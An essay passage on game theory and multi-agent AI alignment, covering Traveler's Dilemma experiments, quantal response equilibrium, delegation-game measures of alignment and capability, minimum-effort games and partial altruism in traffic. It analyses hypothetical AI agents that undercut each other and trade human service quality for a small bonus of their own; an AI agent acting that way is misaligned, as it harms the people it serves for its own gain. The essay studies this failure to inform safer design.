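The experts who claimed 95 to 99 may not have made a mistake. If most of the others claim numbers in the high 90s, the best choice is a number just below theirs. The ten who claimed 100 either made an error or cared about something besides their own winnings, because 100 is not a best reply to any belief about the other player. Becker and colleagues propose treating the experiment as a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure what kind of opponent they face. Most of the claims they observed, though not the claim of 2, can occur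 in an equilibrium of that game.

Ariel Rubinstein, a game theorist, collected a much larger sample on the web between 2002 and 2004. About 2,500 people from seven countries chose a number from 180 to 300, with a bonus of 5. Basu reports that 55% chose 300 and fewer than one in seven chose 180. The people who chose 295 to 299 took 96 seconds on average, compared with about 70 for those who chose 300 or a number from 181 to 294. They seem to have used the extra time to reason a few steps down from 300, then stopped. Because participants weren't paid, this is weaker evidence than the paid experiments.

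None of these experiments set the bonus at the same share of the range as the quality game, where b is 2, or 29% of the range. In the study by Capra and colleagues, claims stayed high when the bonus was 4% of the range and fell when it was 67%, so we can't assume that people would keep quality near 7.

### Why small bonuses leave claims high

The size of the bonus, b, matters once the other player's claim is uncertain. Suppose that a student in the experiment by Capra and colleagues treats all 121 possible claims by the other player as equally likely. Raising a claim from x to x + 1 cents gains the student 1 cent if the other player claims more than x + 1. If the other player claims exactly x + 1, a win becomes a tie, which costs the student b − 1 cents. If the other player claims x, a tie becomes a loss, which costs b cents. The expected change in the student's payoff is therefore (200 −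 x − 2b)/121 cents.

Raising the claim therefore pays as long as x is below 200 − 2b. With a bonus of 5 cents, the best claim against such an opponent is 190 or 191. With a bonus of 80 cents, every increase loses money and the best claim is 80. The equilibrium is the same in both games, but the cost of guessing wrong is very different. With the 5-cent bonus, a student who claims 80 against an opponent's 180 gets 85 cents, but would have received 184 by claiming 179. By the same calculation, the best quality to choose in the quality game against an agent that chooses at random is 3 or 4.

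Real opponents don't choose at random, though, and players can anticipate each other's mistakes. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, takes this into account. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces it to psychologists' experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. People mostly got large differences right and were erratic about small ones. In the theory, players compare expected payoffs in the same way, so they choose better options more often and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

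In the most common version, with two options, a player picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λx)),

where x is the first option's advantage in expected payoff and λ is the player's precision. If λ is 0, the player tosses a coin. As λ grows, the player comes closer to always choosing the better option. Suppose an agent in the quality game considers only 7 and 6 and expects the other to choose 7. Undercutting gains 1. At a λ of 0.2, the agent undercuts with probability 0.55, and at a λ of 2, with probability 0.88. In the finest version of the game, where undercutting gains only 0.005, the probability at a λ of 2 is barely above one half.

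This is an equilibrium because the probabilities each player expects from the other match those that the other's noisy choices produce. When the bonus is small, undercutting gains little, so claims stay spread out, and the spread makes high claims profitable. When the bonus is large, the higher claimant loses a lot, so players lower their claims. Others expect this and lower theirs further, so a modest incentive can shift the whole distribution. Goeree and colleagues note that quantal response equilibria converge to Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. In the quality game, that means convergence to 0.

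Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any game and so predicts nothing. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only if the errors can be distributed differently for each option. Under the usual assumption that errors are independent and identically distributed, players must choose equally good options with equal probability and better options with higher probability, which the data could contradict. The reply seems sound, but λ still has to be estimated from data, so we cannot use the theory to predict in advance how far a new group of players will be from the Nash equilibrium.

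Capraro (2013), in *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, doubts that computational mistakes or limited reasoning explain behaviour so far from the equilibrium when the bonus is small. In his theory, players forecast how the game would go if they formed coalitions, then act on the most favourable forecast. This theory also predicts less cooperation as the bonus rises, so the basic pattern in the experiments fits both accounts.

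Concern for the other player would also produce this pattern. Basu suggests that many people don't want to let down a fellow traveller for one more dollar. In the experiment by Capra and colleagues, if both players claim the maximum and the bonus is 5 cents, a player who undercuts by one cent gains 4 cents and the other loses 6. Someone who values the other player's money at two thirds of their own would keep the maximum claim. With a bonus of 80 cents, the gain is 79 cents and the other's loss is 81, so only someone who values the other's money nearly as much as their own would do so.

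*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* describes a test that varied the two players' bonuses separately. Changing a player's own bonus accounted for the whole effect of changing both. When a player's own bonus was low, raising the other player's bonus lowered claims. So people respond mainly to what they could gain by undercutting, but they also give some thought to the other player's temptation to do the same.

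The choice between these explanations matters for AI agents. If people keep their claims high because they choose imprecisely, agents built to optimise more exactly will lose that protection. If people do so because they care about each other or think as a group, more precision need not change anything, but a designer would have to give the agents that disposition. But in the model in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, players can always pick the better of the claims they compare and still reach high claims, provided they try a wide enough variety. On that account, the protection comes from comparing distant claims instead of only the next number down, and an exact optimiser could do that too.

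### Whether such agents are nearly aligned

A sceptic can accept all the mathematics and still deny that the quality game is about nearly aligned agents. At (7, 7), an agent chooses a perk for itself over a better service for humanity, and it would do the same at every level down to 1. We would hardly call an employee who did this almost perfectly loyal. The selfishness level supports the sceptic, because it is the same for these agents as for the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

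Conitzer and Oesterheld base their description on the distance between payoffs, which does guarantee that the agent ranks some outcomes as humans do. If two outcomes differ in quality by more than B, the bonus can't make up the difference, so the agent prefers the better one. This guarantee covers only differences of more than 4 in the original table, but every difference of more than 0.03 in the finest version. An agent in the finest version would never accept a noticeably worse service in exchange for the bonus.

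Comparing how the agents and the humans rank outcomes doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. Among the 64 outcomes in the original table, 1,708 pairs differ in quality, and an agent prefers the worse service in 306 of them, or 18%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the average of the two utilities as the human objective, the share is two pairs out of five, or 40%. In the finest version of the quality game, the share is about 0.2%. So the agents' ranking also comes arbitrarily close to the human one.

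The sceptic is right that some of the remaining disagreements are crucial. They include disagreements about whether it is better for an agent tied with the other above 0 to stay or to go one step lower. If both agents ranked all outcomes exactly as humans do, (7, 7) would be an equilibrium, because neither could gain by leaving it. The result therefore requires some disagreement about rankings. A measure of agreement that averages over all outcomes can be close to perfect despite this disagreement, because most pairs of outcomes don't involve the choice between staying at a tie and undercutting it.

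But the harm that one agent does on its own is small. An agent from the finest version, paired with a fixed component of quality 7, will deliver 6.99. Anyone who tested it this way would find the service almost flawless and could justifiably call the agent nearly aligned. If a second agent of the same kind replaces the fixed component, the equilibrium quality is 0. The employee in the sceptic's comparison never cuts quality by more than 0.01 at a time, and the loss becomes large only because each cut gives the other agent a reason to make the next one.

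The objection also depends on the bonus being a flaw in the agents. If each agent's own principal wants the bonus, the agents are not disloyal, and the only equilibrium is still 0.

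## Agents that serve different people perfectly

Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two principals' wishes conflict although neither is selfish in the ordinary sense. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Both value fighting global warming at 2 units of utility per dollar, whichever fund the dollar comes from. Fund 1 values cleaning Town 1's streets at 3 units per dollar, and Fund 2 values cleaning Town 2's streets at the same rate. Neither cares about the other town's streets. Each fund is managed by an AI agent that shares its values exactly.

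| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 cleans Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40,000, 40,000 | 20,000, 50,000 |
| **Fund 1 cleans Town 1** | 50,000, 20,000 | 30,000, 30,000 |

If both give to climate charities, each fund gets 2 × 20,000 = 40,000. If Fund 1 spends its money at home instead, it gets 30,000 from its own streets and 20,000 from Fund 2's climate donation, while Fund 2 gets only 20,000. If both spend at home, each gets 30,000.

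This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Every dollar that a fund moves from climate to streets raises its own payoff by 1 and lowers the other fund's by 2, whatever the other does. Both agents therefore spend everything on streets, even if they are free to split the money, and each fund's payoff is 10,000 lower than it could have been. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that both funds would benefit if each could make its climate donation conditional on the other's.

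The dilemma arises when a dollar for the streets is worth between 2 and 4 units to the local fund. Below 2, each fund prefers to give to climate, and above 4, both are better off with clean streets.

People already delegate this way. Dube (2026) observes in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* that advertisers leave their bidding to software and users hand tasks to language-model agents.

### Cars and passengers

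In practice an agent may also misread its principal, and the two kinds of failure can occur together. The delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues keep them apart with separate payoffs for agents and principals. Their example of two self-driving cars, described earlier with the cars' payoffs only, also has passengers:

| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: motorway** | cars 3, 3; passengers 2, 3 | cars 6, 2; passengers 3, 3 |
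| **First car: beachfront** | cars 2, 6; passengers 4, 6 | cars 0, 0; passengers 3, 0 |

Both cars take the motorway, which gives the passengers payoffs of 2 and 3, an average of 2.5. If the first car had taken the beachfront road, its passenger would have had the sea view, the second passenger would have had an empty motorway, and the average would have been 5.

Better cooperation between the cars might not help. The cars average 4 whichever way they split up, so they have no reason to choose the split their passengers prefer, which gives the passengers an average of 5 instead of 3. Perfect alignment would help more, because the best outcome would be an equilibrium if each car had its passenger's utility function. But the opposite split would also be an equilibrium, since neither passenger would gain if only their own car switched.

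### Measuring alignment and capability

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, which usually run from 0 to 1. Two describe how well a principal controls its agent, and two describe how well the agents cooperate.

The same preferences can have many utility functions, so two functions must be in a standard form before anyone can compare them. A utility function is a list of numbers, one per outcome. Subtract a constant from the whole list to centre it, then divide by the length of the centred list. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average and use the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of squares. If u is the agent's standardised list and v is its principal's, then

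individual alignment = 1 − ½ × length of (u − v).

This score is 1 if the agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. With the choices made in the experiments, the formula becomes 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agent's and the principal's utilities over all outcomes. If the two sets of utilities are uncorrelated, the score is 0.29.

For the cars, Sourbut and colleagues use a simpler standard form, which centres each list on the midpoint of its range and takes the largest entry as its length. The first car then scores 1/3 and the second 5/6. Centring on the average and using the Euclidean length gives 0.24 and 0.90 instead. The second car is better aligned under both methods, but a score such as 0.9 means little unless we know how it was calculated.

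An agent's individual capability is how close it comes to its best available reply, given what the others do:

individual capability = (payoff obtained − worst available payoff) / (best available payoff − worst available payoff).

In the quality game, an agent facing a 7 gets as little as 4 if it chooses 0 and as much as 10 if it chooses 6. If it chooses 7, it gets 9, so its capability is 5/6. In an approximate equilibrium in this framework, each agent falls short of its best payoff by at most a stated fraction ε of the gap between its worst and best payoffs, rather than by a fixed number of units.

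Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the agents' total welfare. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the lengths of the agents' centred lists, which show how strong their preferences are. Add up the centred lists and divide by the sum of the lengths to get the imaginary agent's list, W. Then

collective alignment = 1 − weighted average of the lengths of (W − uᵢ),

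where uᵢ is agent i's standardised list and its weight is its share of the total of the lengths. The measure is 1 only if all the agents have the same preferences. For two agents whose preferences are equally strong, it is the same as the formula for individual alignment, applied to the two agents instead of an agent and its principal.

Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents close. If w is the lowest average welfare they achieve,

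collective capability = (w − w_ε) / (w* − w₀),

where w* is the agents' highest possible welfare, w₀ is their welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium and w_ε is their welfare in the worst approximate equilibrium that their individual capabilities allow. Agents that make no mistakes have w_ε = w₀. The agents of the two funds score 0 if both spend at home and 1 if both give to climate. It doesn't matter whether they get there by binding commitments, communication, norms or institutions.

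Alignment is a property of the game, and capability of how the agents play it. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay the same, so good scores on three of them don't rule out a bad score on the fourth.

### Perfect control and almost total loss

The funds lose 10,000 each, which is a third of the range between their best and worst payoffs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect control is compatible with losing almost the entire range. Their proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a small number x. With x = 0.01, the payoffs are:

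| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.995, 0.995 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 0.005, 0.005 |

In general, each principal gets 1 − x/2 if both agents cooperate and x/2 if both defect. Defection is strictly dominant because it yields 1 rather than 1 − x/2 when the other agent cooperates, and x/2 rather than 0 when the other defects. Each agent has exactly its principal's preferences and plays its best reply, so both forms of control are perfect. Yet in the only equilibrium, each principal gets 1 − x less than under mutual cooperation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x can be as small as we like. If x = 0.01, an agent that defects while the other cooperates gains 0.005 and lowers the other side's payoff by 0.995.

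One might object that these principals' interests are poorly aligned to begin with. The collective alignment of the game above, as calculated in the experiments, is only about 0.29, and it stays below 0.3 in every symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. This is because the two players' payoffs are negatively correlated over the four outcomes: when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the highest payoff and the cooperator gets the lowest.

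A game with more strategies has no such ceiling. The second proof uses a Traveler's Dilemma with k strategies and a step of x = 1/(k + 1). The agents get 1 − x each for a tie at the top level, 1 − 2x for a tie one level lower, and so on down to x at the bottom. If one agent goes a level below the other, it gets 2x more than a tie at its own level would pay, and the other agent gets x less than that tie. Undercutting from a tie therefore always gains x, and the agents end up at the bottom for the same reasons as in the quality game. The principals lose 1 − 2x out of a payoff range of 1, even though the two agents' payoffs never differ by more than 3x. As k grows, the loss approaches the whole range while collective alignment approaches 1.

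The quality game shows the same thing with numbers we already have, if we take each agent's bonus to be something its own principal wants:

| Game | Collective alignment | Loss in the only equilibrium, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Two charitable funds | 0.05 | 33% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with x = 0.01 | 0.29 | 99% |
| Quality game, bonus 4, step 1 | 0.29 | 70% |
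| Quality game, bonus 0.3, step 0.1 | 0.91 | 97% |
| Quality game, bonus 0.03, step 0.01 | 0.99 | 99.7% |

The funds have the lowest score, even though they sound like natural allies, because their conflicting interests are large compared with their shared ones. Each fund's payoff differs by 30,000 between the two outcomes in which only one fund gives to climate, but by only 10,000 between both giving to climate and both spending at home. The principals in the last row lose almost everything even though they agree about almost everything. These games were chosen for their bad outcomes, so they provide little evidence about typical games. But they do show that a collective alignment of 0.9, or even 0.99, does not guarantee safety.

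A natural fix is to give more weight to outcomes that the agents are likely to reach. Sourbut and colleagues considered this but rejected it, because they want to keep alignment separate from capability, and which outcomes are likely depends on how capable the agents are. The weighting would not help in the quality game anyway, because the only likely outcome there is the tie at 0, where the agents get the same payoff and have nothing to disagree about.

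### When a small mistake is enough

Small errors can also ruin a game whose only exact equilibrium is ideal. In the third of these proofs, two agents each choose A, B or C. If both choose A, each gets 1, the best payoff in the game. Suppose instead that both choose B. With the numbers ε = 0.05 and x = 0.01, the choices available to an agent facing B are worth:

| Reply to B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
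| Payoff | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0 |

An agent that stays at B gets 95% of what is available, so its individual capability is 0.95. Two such agents can both stay at B and get 0.0095 each, less than a hundredth of what they could have. Nobody would want to play C, but including it in the game sets the bottom of the scale at 0, which makes the shortfall at B look small. Since x can be any small number, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range.

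This failure is much more fragile than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one agent notices that A is worth 0.0005 more and switches, the other agent's payoff rises from 0.0095 to 0.95, and that agent then gains by switching to A too. More exact agents would therefore escape this failure, whereas in the quality game the more exact agents are the ones that start undercutting.

Many games are less sensitive to small mistakes. If every approximate equilibrium lies close to an exact one, Sourbut and colleagues can bound the harm these mistakes do. The bound grows in proportion to the distance between the two equilibria and to the range of the players' payoffs.

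### What limits the principals' loss

The main theorem combines these failures into an upper limit on the principals' loss, meaning the difference between their highest possible average welfare and the average they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

Here n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent i, and CC is the agents' collective capability.

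The first term is the loss that misaligned agents can cause. Mᵢ is the length of principal i's centred utility list, so misalignment matters more when the principal has more at stake. K converts a distance over all outcomes into the largest possible difference at any one outcome, and is 1 for the Euclidean length. The term can be large even for well-aligned agents. If the two funds' agents each had an alignment of 0.9, it would allow a loss of about 8,900, nearly as much as the funds lose through their dilemma.

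The bracket contains the two losses that arise in the agents' own game. The term w₀ − w_ε is the loss that individual mistakes can cause, as in the game with A, B and C. The term (1 − CC)(w* − w₀) is the loss from the agents' failure to cooperate. The factor r converts the agents' units of utility into the principals'.

R is left over when no single conversion rate fits every pair of principal and agent. Sourbut and colleagues treat it as a matter of fairness. They show that perfectly aligned, perfectly capable and perfectly cooperative agents reach an outcome that is not Pareto-dominated for the principals, but not necessarily the one with the highest welfare. Suppose that Fund 1's agent expresses its fund's preferences in numbers three times as large. It still represents those preferences exactly, but the agents' total utility is now 160,000 if both funds give to climate and 170,000 if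 only Fund 2 does. Agents that maximise their total would therefore have Fund 1 clean its streets while Fund 2 gives to climate. Fund 2 would get 20,000, less than the 30,000 it gets with no cooperation at all. An agent acting only for Fund 2 would refuse this deal, yet the agents would get a perfect score for collective capability. R is zero if all the conversion rates are equal or if the agents have identical preferences.

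When the agents are perfectly aligned, have equal scales, make no mistakes and do not cooperate, only the term (1 − CC)(w* − w₀) remains. For the two funds this is 40,000 − 30,000, so the limit is exactly the 10,000 they lose. This match is unsurprising, because collective capability is itself a measure of how much welfare the agents achieve. The theorem attributes the loss to the agents' failure to cooperate, but it can't be used to predict whether a given pair of agents will cooperate. It does link the two games by showing that if alignment is high and the scales match, the principals can't do much worse than their agents.

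Collective alignment enters the theorem only through R. It matters mainly in a separate result about the *ideal* welfare, which the players would have if each could get its favourite outcome at the same time. The gap between this ideal and the welfare of the best available outcome is at most (K/n) × Σ mᵢ × (1 − collective alignment). High collective alignment therefore guarantees that an outcome close to the ideal exists, but not that the agents will reach it, and they don't in the Traveler's Dilemma.

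### Random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested how the measures affect the principals' welfare in randomly generated games. In their main experiment, they varied one measure at a time from 0 to 1 and held the others at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. They identified the outcomes in which the agents' welfare was as high as the chosen capabilities required, then averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes.

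The principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. Low collective alignment limited the principals' welfare even when everything else was nearly ideal. The overall pattern was the same in further runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, and with the other measures held at values from 0 to 1. The theoretical limits became looser in larger games and when the fixed measures were low. In a separate set of 100,000 simulated games, principals could lose welfare even when their agents were perfectly aligned and lost none themselves, if the conversion rates were unequal.

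The finding that alignment matters most should not be read as contradicting the proofs. The agents in these experiments made no choices, because the researchers fixed their collective capability in advance. Setting it at 0.9 assumed away most of the cooperation failure that causes the bad outcome in the Traveler's Dilemma. Random payoffs are also unlikely to produce the long series of small incentives to undercut the other player that the game depends on. The experiments show how welfare varies on average at a given level of cooperation.

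Capability is hard to infer from behaviour. In another test, on 100 random games of each of several sizes, Sourbut and colleagues estimated the measures from samples of outcomes and payoffs, and could estimate alignment far more accurately than capability. To judge capability, an observer must know what better and worse options the agents had, but agents of fixed capability may never try those options. The method also requires observing the agents both alone and together. A developer who relies on such estimates will therefore know least about capability, the measure that separates the good outcome from the bad one in the proofs.

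The tests considered only pure strategies, because no known method finds all the randomised approximate equilibria of larger games. The theory also assumes that each principal has exactly one agent, which leaves out a company whose assistant serves millions of people at once, and several agents that work for the same person. It also assumes that the principals can't act for themselves. In practice, the boards of the two funds might telephone each other and agree to give to climate charities. But a board that overruled its agent alone would cut its own fund's payoff from 30,000 to 20,000, so stepping in helps only if both boards do it together.

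## Why shared goals and partial altruism do not guarantee good equilibria

The losses in the quality game came from a conflict over the bonus, however small. If the bonus is zero, the conflict disappears. Both agents then get exactly q, their collective alignment is 1, and an agent that undercuts the other lowers its own payoff by as much as it lowers the humans'.

Full agreement removes the incentive to undercut, but not the bad equilibria. Every tie is now an equilibrium, as it is with any bonus smaller than twice the step between quality levels. That includes (0, 0), where both agents and the humans get 0.

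The tie at 0 is a weak trap, though. Without a bonus, choosing 7 is never worse than choosing anything else, so an agent with the slightest doubt that the other will choose 0 should choose 7. This is no longer true once quality costs something. If each unit of quality costs 0.1 to provide, an agent that moves alone from (0, 0) to 7 loses 0.7, while an agent that moves alone from (7, 7) to 6 loses 1 and saves only 0.1. At each of the eight ties, an agent that changes its choice alone is now worse off. This remains true if each agent counts the other's costs as its own, because neither can change the other's costs. Two agents with the same objective can therefore be stuck at 0.

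### Groups that sink to the lowest effort

Games with this structure are called minimum-effort games. The best-known experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), had groups of 14 to 16 students play one for ten rounds. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. The students couldn't talk, and after each round they learned the lowest effort.

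Participants' choices were widely scattered at first but quickly moved towards the lowest effort. By the tenth round, 72% of participants had reached an effort of 1. Weber (2006) notes in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups after the third round.

Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free for some of the same groups, which turned the game into the quality game without a bonus. In the first round, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. So the students understood what was good for the group, and most chose it when it carried no risk. When the cost returned, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7.

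The size of the group made a great difference. Weber collected results from several studies with seven effort levels, and compared the lowest effort in each group in the fifth round:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

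In the experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, pairs did this well only if they stayed together. Crawford reports that when students met a new partner in each round, their efforts drifted without a clear trend.

Large groups fail because a student who chooses 7 has to rely on many other people. Suppose a student considers only 7 and 1 and expects the others to do the same. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays $0.70. So 7 is better if the chance that all the others choose it is more than one half. That takes 50% confidence in one person in a pair, but about 95% confidence in each of 14 people in a group of 15, if they choose independently.

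If the student wanted to maximise the total earnings of all 15, raising the minimum from 1 to 7 would be worth $18 to the group, while the student's extra effort would cost 60 cents. Choosing 7 would then make sense if the student were about 78% confident that each of the others would do the same. A shared goal lets people try for the good equilibrium with less confidence in each other, but someone who expects the others to choose 1 should still choose 1.

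The cost of effort matters in the same way. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes a two-player version that Goeree and Holt ran with efforts from 110 to 170. When a unit of effort cost a tenth of what a unit of the minimum was worth, the players chose 170. When it cost nine tenths, they failed to coordinate and chose 110 about half the time. Every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium in both versions, so the set of equilibria does not predict this difference.

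Large groups outside the laboratory often coordinate, and Weber thought this might be because they start small. He began with pairs and added people on a schedule that everyone knew, until 12 were playing. When newcomers could see the lowest effort in all earlier rounds, several groups stayed above the minimum effort of 1, and some reached 12 members with everyone choosing 7. No group that started with 12 people settled above 1, nor did any whose newcomers had not seen its history. The goals and payoffs were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the players could expect of each other.

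### Teams of identical agents

AI agents have an advantage over students because a developer can train many copies of one program together. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies what such training can reach when all the agents receive the same payoff. The best outcome of such a game is always an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it. But a developer can rarely search every combination of strategies in a large game, so training usually makes small improvements to one shared strategy until no small change helps. The result is a *local optimum*, which may be far worse than the best outcome.

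Emmons and colleagues prove that if the agents have interchangeable roles, any such local optimum is a Nash equilibrium, so no single agent can improve the payoff, even by a large change in its behaviour. Suppose one agent could improve the payoff by switching to some action. If all the agents shifted a tiny probability to that action, any resulting change would almost always be in only one agent's behaviour, because the chance that two change at once is far smaller. The shared payoff would therefore rise on average, which means the original strategy was not a local optimum.

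This makes the team stable, but it can also leave the team stuck at a local optimum. A developer cannot improve on that optimum by retraining one copy while keeping the others fixed, and would have to change at least two copies together.

In the quality game without a bonus or costs, (0, 0) is not a local optimum. If both copies move a probability δ from 0 to 7, average quality rises to 7δ². But for a δ of 1%, the improvement is only 0.0007, and the slope of the payoff at δ = 0 is zero, so a method that follows the slope would not move. If the shared payoff includes the cost of 0.1 per unit, the same move adds 7δ² in quality and subtracts 1.4δ in costs, which lowers the payoff for any δ below 20%. (0, 0) is then a local optimum, although the copies would get 5.6 instead of 0 if both chose 7.

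Other local optima are less stable. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, one group of people needs a taxi home and another needs one to work. Two identical taxis each choose a group. The shared payoff is 2 if they choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same one. If both must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, which yields 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because the other's coin toss makes its own choice irrelevant. But suppose one taxi starts choosing the work group 60% of the time. The other then does best by always choosing the home group, which raises the average to 1.6. The first can then raise it to 2 by always choosing the work group.

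Emmons and colleagues prove that this difference between the two examples is general. Except in certain degenerate games, a local optimum of the shared strategy remains a local optimum when agents can make small joint changes in different directions if and only if it involves no randomising. So the coin-tossing taxis can move to a better outcome through small changes, whereas agents that all choose 0 with certainty will return to 0 after a small disturbance.

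To see how common unstable optima are, the researchers generated 100 games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were random, the best shared strategy they could find involved randomising in 36% to 60% of games. It never did in games designed to give the highest payoffs when all players choose the same action. A single training run found the best shared strategy up to 93% of the time in small random games, but as little as 24% of the time in harder ones. The best of ten runs from different starting points found it at least 87% of the time. These games are tiny, and the researchers could only compare each run with the best of 20 attempts, so the true optimum may sometimes have been better.

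If the agents' payoffs differ slightly, the theorem holds approximately. The local optimum is then an approximate equilibrium, in which an agent that changes only its own strategy can gain at most a constant times the difference in payoffs. The constant depends on the game.

### Roads with selfish and altruistic drivers

A developer usually controls only some of the agents in a system. For example, self-driving cars that aim to reduce everyone's travel time would share roads with people who want to get home quickly. Researchers model this as a *nonatomic congestion game*, in which each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect any delay noticeably. The delay on each road depends on x, the amount of traffic on it. A selfish driver takes the quickest route. An altruistic driver adds the extra delay they cause others to their own, so they count a road with delay x as 2x.

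Suppose that one unit of traffic can take two roads, one with a constant delay of 1 and one with a delay of x, where x is the share of traffic using it. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and the total travel time is 1. Altruists also count the delay they add for others, so they stop joining the second road when 2x reaches 1. Traffic then splits evenly and the total falls to 3/4. The price of anarchy, which here is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, falls from 4/3 to 1. If only a quarter of the drivers are altruistic, they take the slower road and the total is about 0.81.

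When all drivers are altruistic, every equilibrium of such a game is optimal, whatever the network. This is because total travel time changes smoothly as drivers move, and if no small shift of traffic can reduce it, no large one can either. The quality game gives a much weaker guarantee. In the version with costs, one agent's move away from 0 only makes things worse until the other moves too.

The guarantee doesn't extend to mixed traffic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, measures the possible harm by the *perversity index*. This is the total travel time with some altruists divided by the total if they all became selfish, in the worst case over a class of networks. Three roads are enough to produce that worst case. Suppose that half of the traffic consists of self-driving cars, which may not use the tunnel:

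| Road | Delay | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 2 | Everyone |
| Bridge | 2x | Everyone |
| Tunnel | 1 | Human drivers only |

If all the traffic is selfish, the self-driving cars can take the bridge and the human drivers the tunnel. Traffic on the bridge is then 1/2, so its delay is 1 and everyone's trip takes 1. The total is also 1, and no other division of the traffic does better.

If the self-driving cars are altruistic, they count both their own travel time on the bridge, 2x, and the delay they add for others, also 2x. When traffic is 1/2, the sum is 2, the same as the detour's travel time, so they are equally willing to take either route. If they take the detour, human drivers move from the tunnel to the bridge until it is as slow as before. The human drivers' trips still take 1 and the altruists' take 2, so the total travel time rises to 1.5.

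The altruists are indifferent here, and other equilibria have totals anywhere between 1 and 1.5. But if the detour takes 1.98 instead of 2, all the altruists take it in the only equilibrium, and the total is 1.49. This outcome is Pareto-dominated, since the human drivers gain nothing from the altruists' sacrifice. Each altruist correctly calculates that returning to the bridge alone would add more delay than it saved if the other drivers stayed where they were. But the altruists don't account for human drivers filling any space they leave on the bridge.

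Brown proves a formula for *series-parallel* networks, which are built by joining roads, or smaller networks of this kind, end to end or side by side. If delays are polynomials of degree p or less, the perversity index is 1 + p × s, where s is the altruistic or selfish share of traffic, whichever is smaller. The harm therefore peaks when half of the traffic is altruistic, and it vanishes as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1. It also grows with p, because steeper delays make altruists accept longer detours.

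| Highest power of x in the delays | Worst harm from half altruists, relative to all-selfish traffic | Worst harm from all-selfish traffic, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

With linear delays, partial altruism can do more harm than selfishness whenever altruists make up between a third and two thirds of the traffic. The title of Brown's paper refers to this comparison between the worst network for partial altruism and the worst network for selfishness. The comparison doesn't imply that adding altruists to an ordinary road network will usually make traffic worse. Tolls that charge drivers for the delay they cause carry the same risk, since Brown notes that they create an artificial altruism and that some drivers may ignore them.

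### When altruism improves the worst equilibrium

In simpler games, more altruism reliably helps. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, study games in which each player is large enough to affect the others. In one class, every player picks a single resource, such as a machine to run a job on, from the same list, and delays rise linearly with the number of users. If a share a of the players is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

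(4 − 2a)/(3 − a).

This is 4/3 without altruists, 1.2 when half of the players are altruistic and 1 when all are. Chen and colleagues prove it for equilibria in which no player randomises. They also show that when players randomise, the price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any level of altruism.

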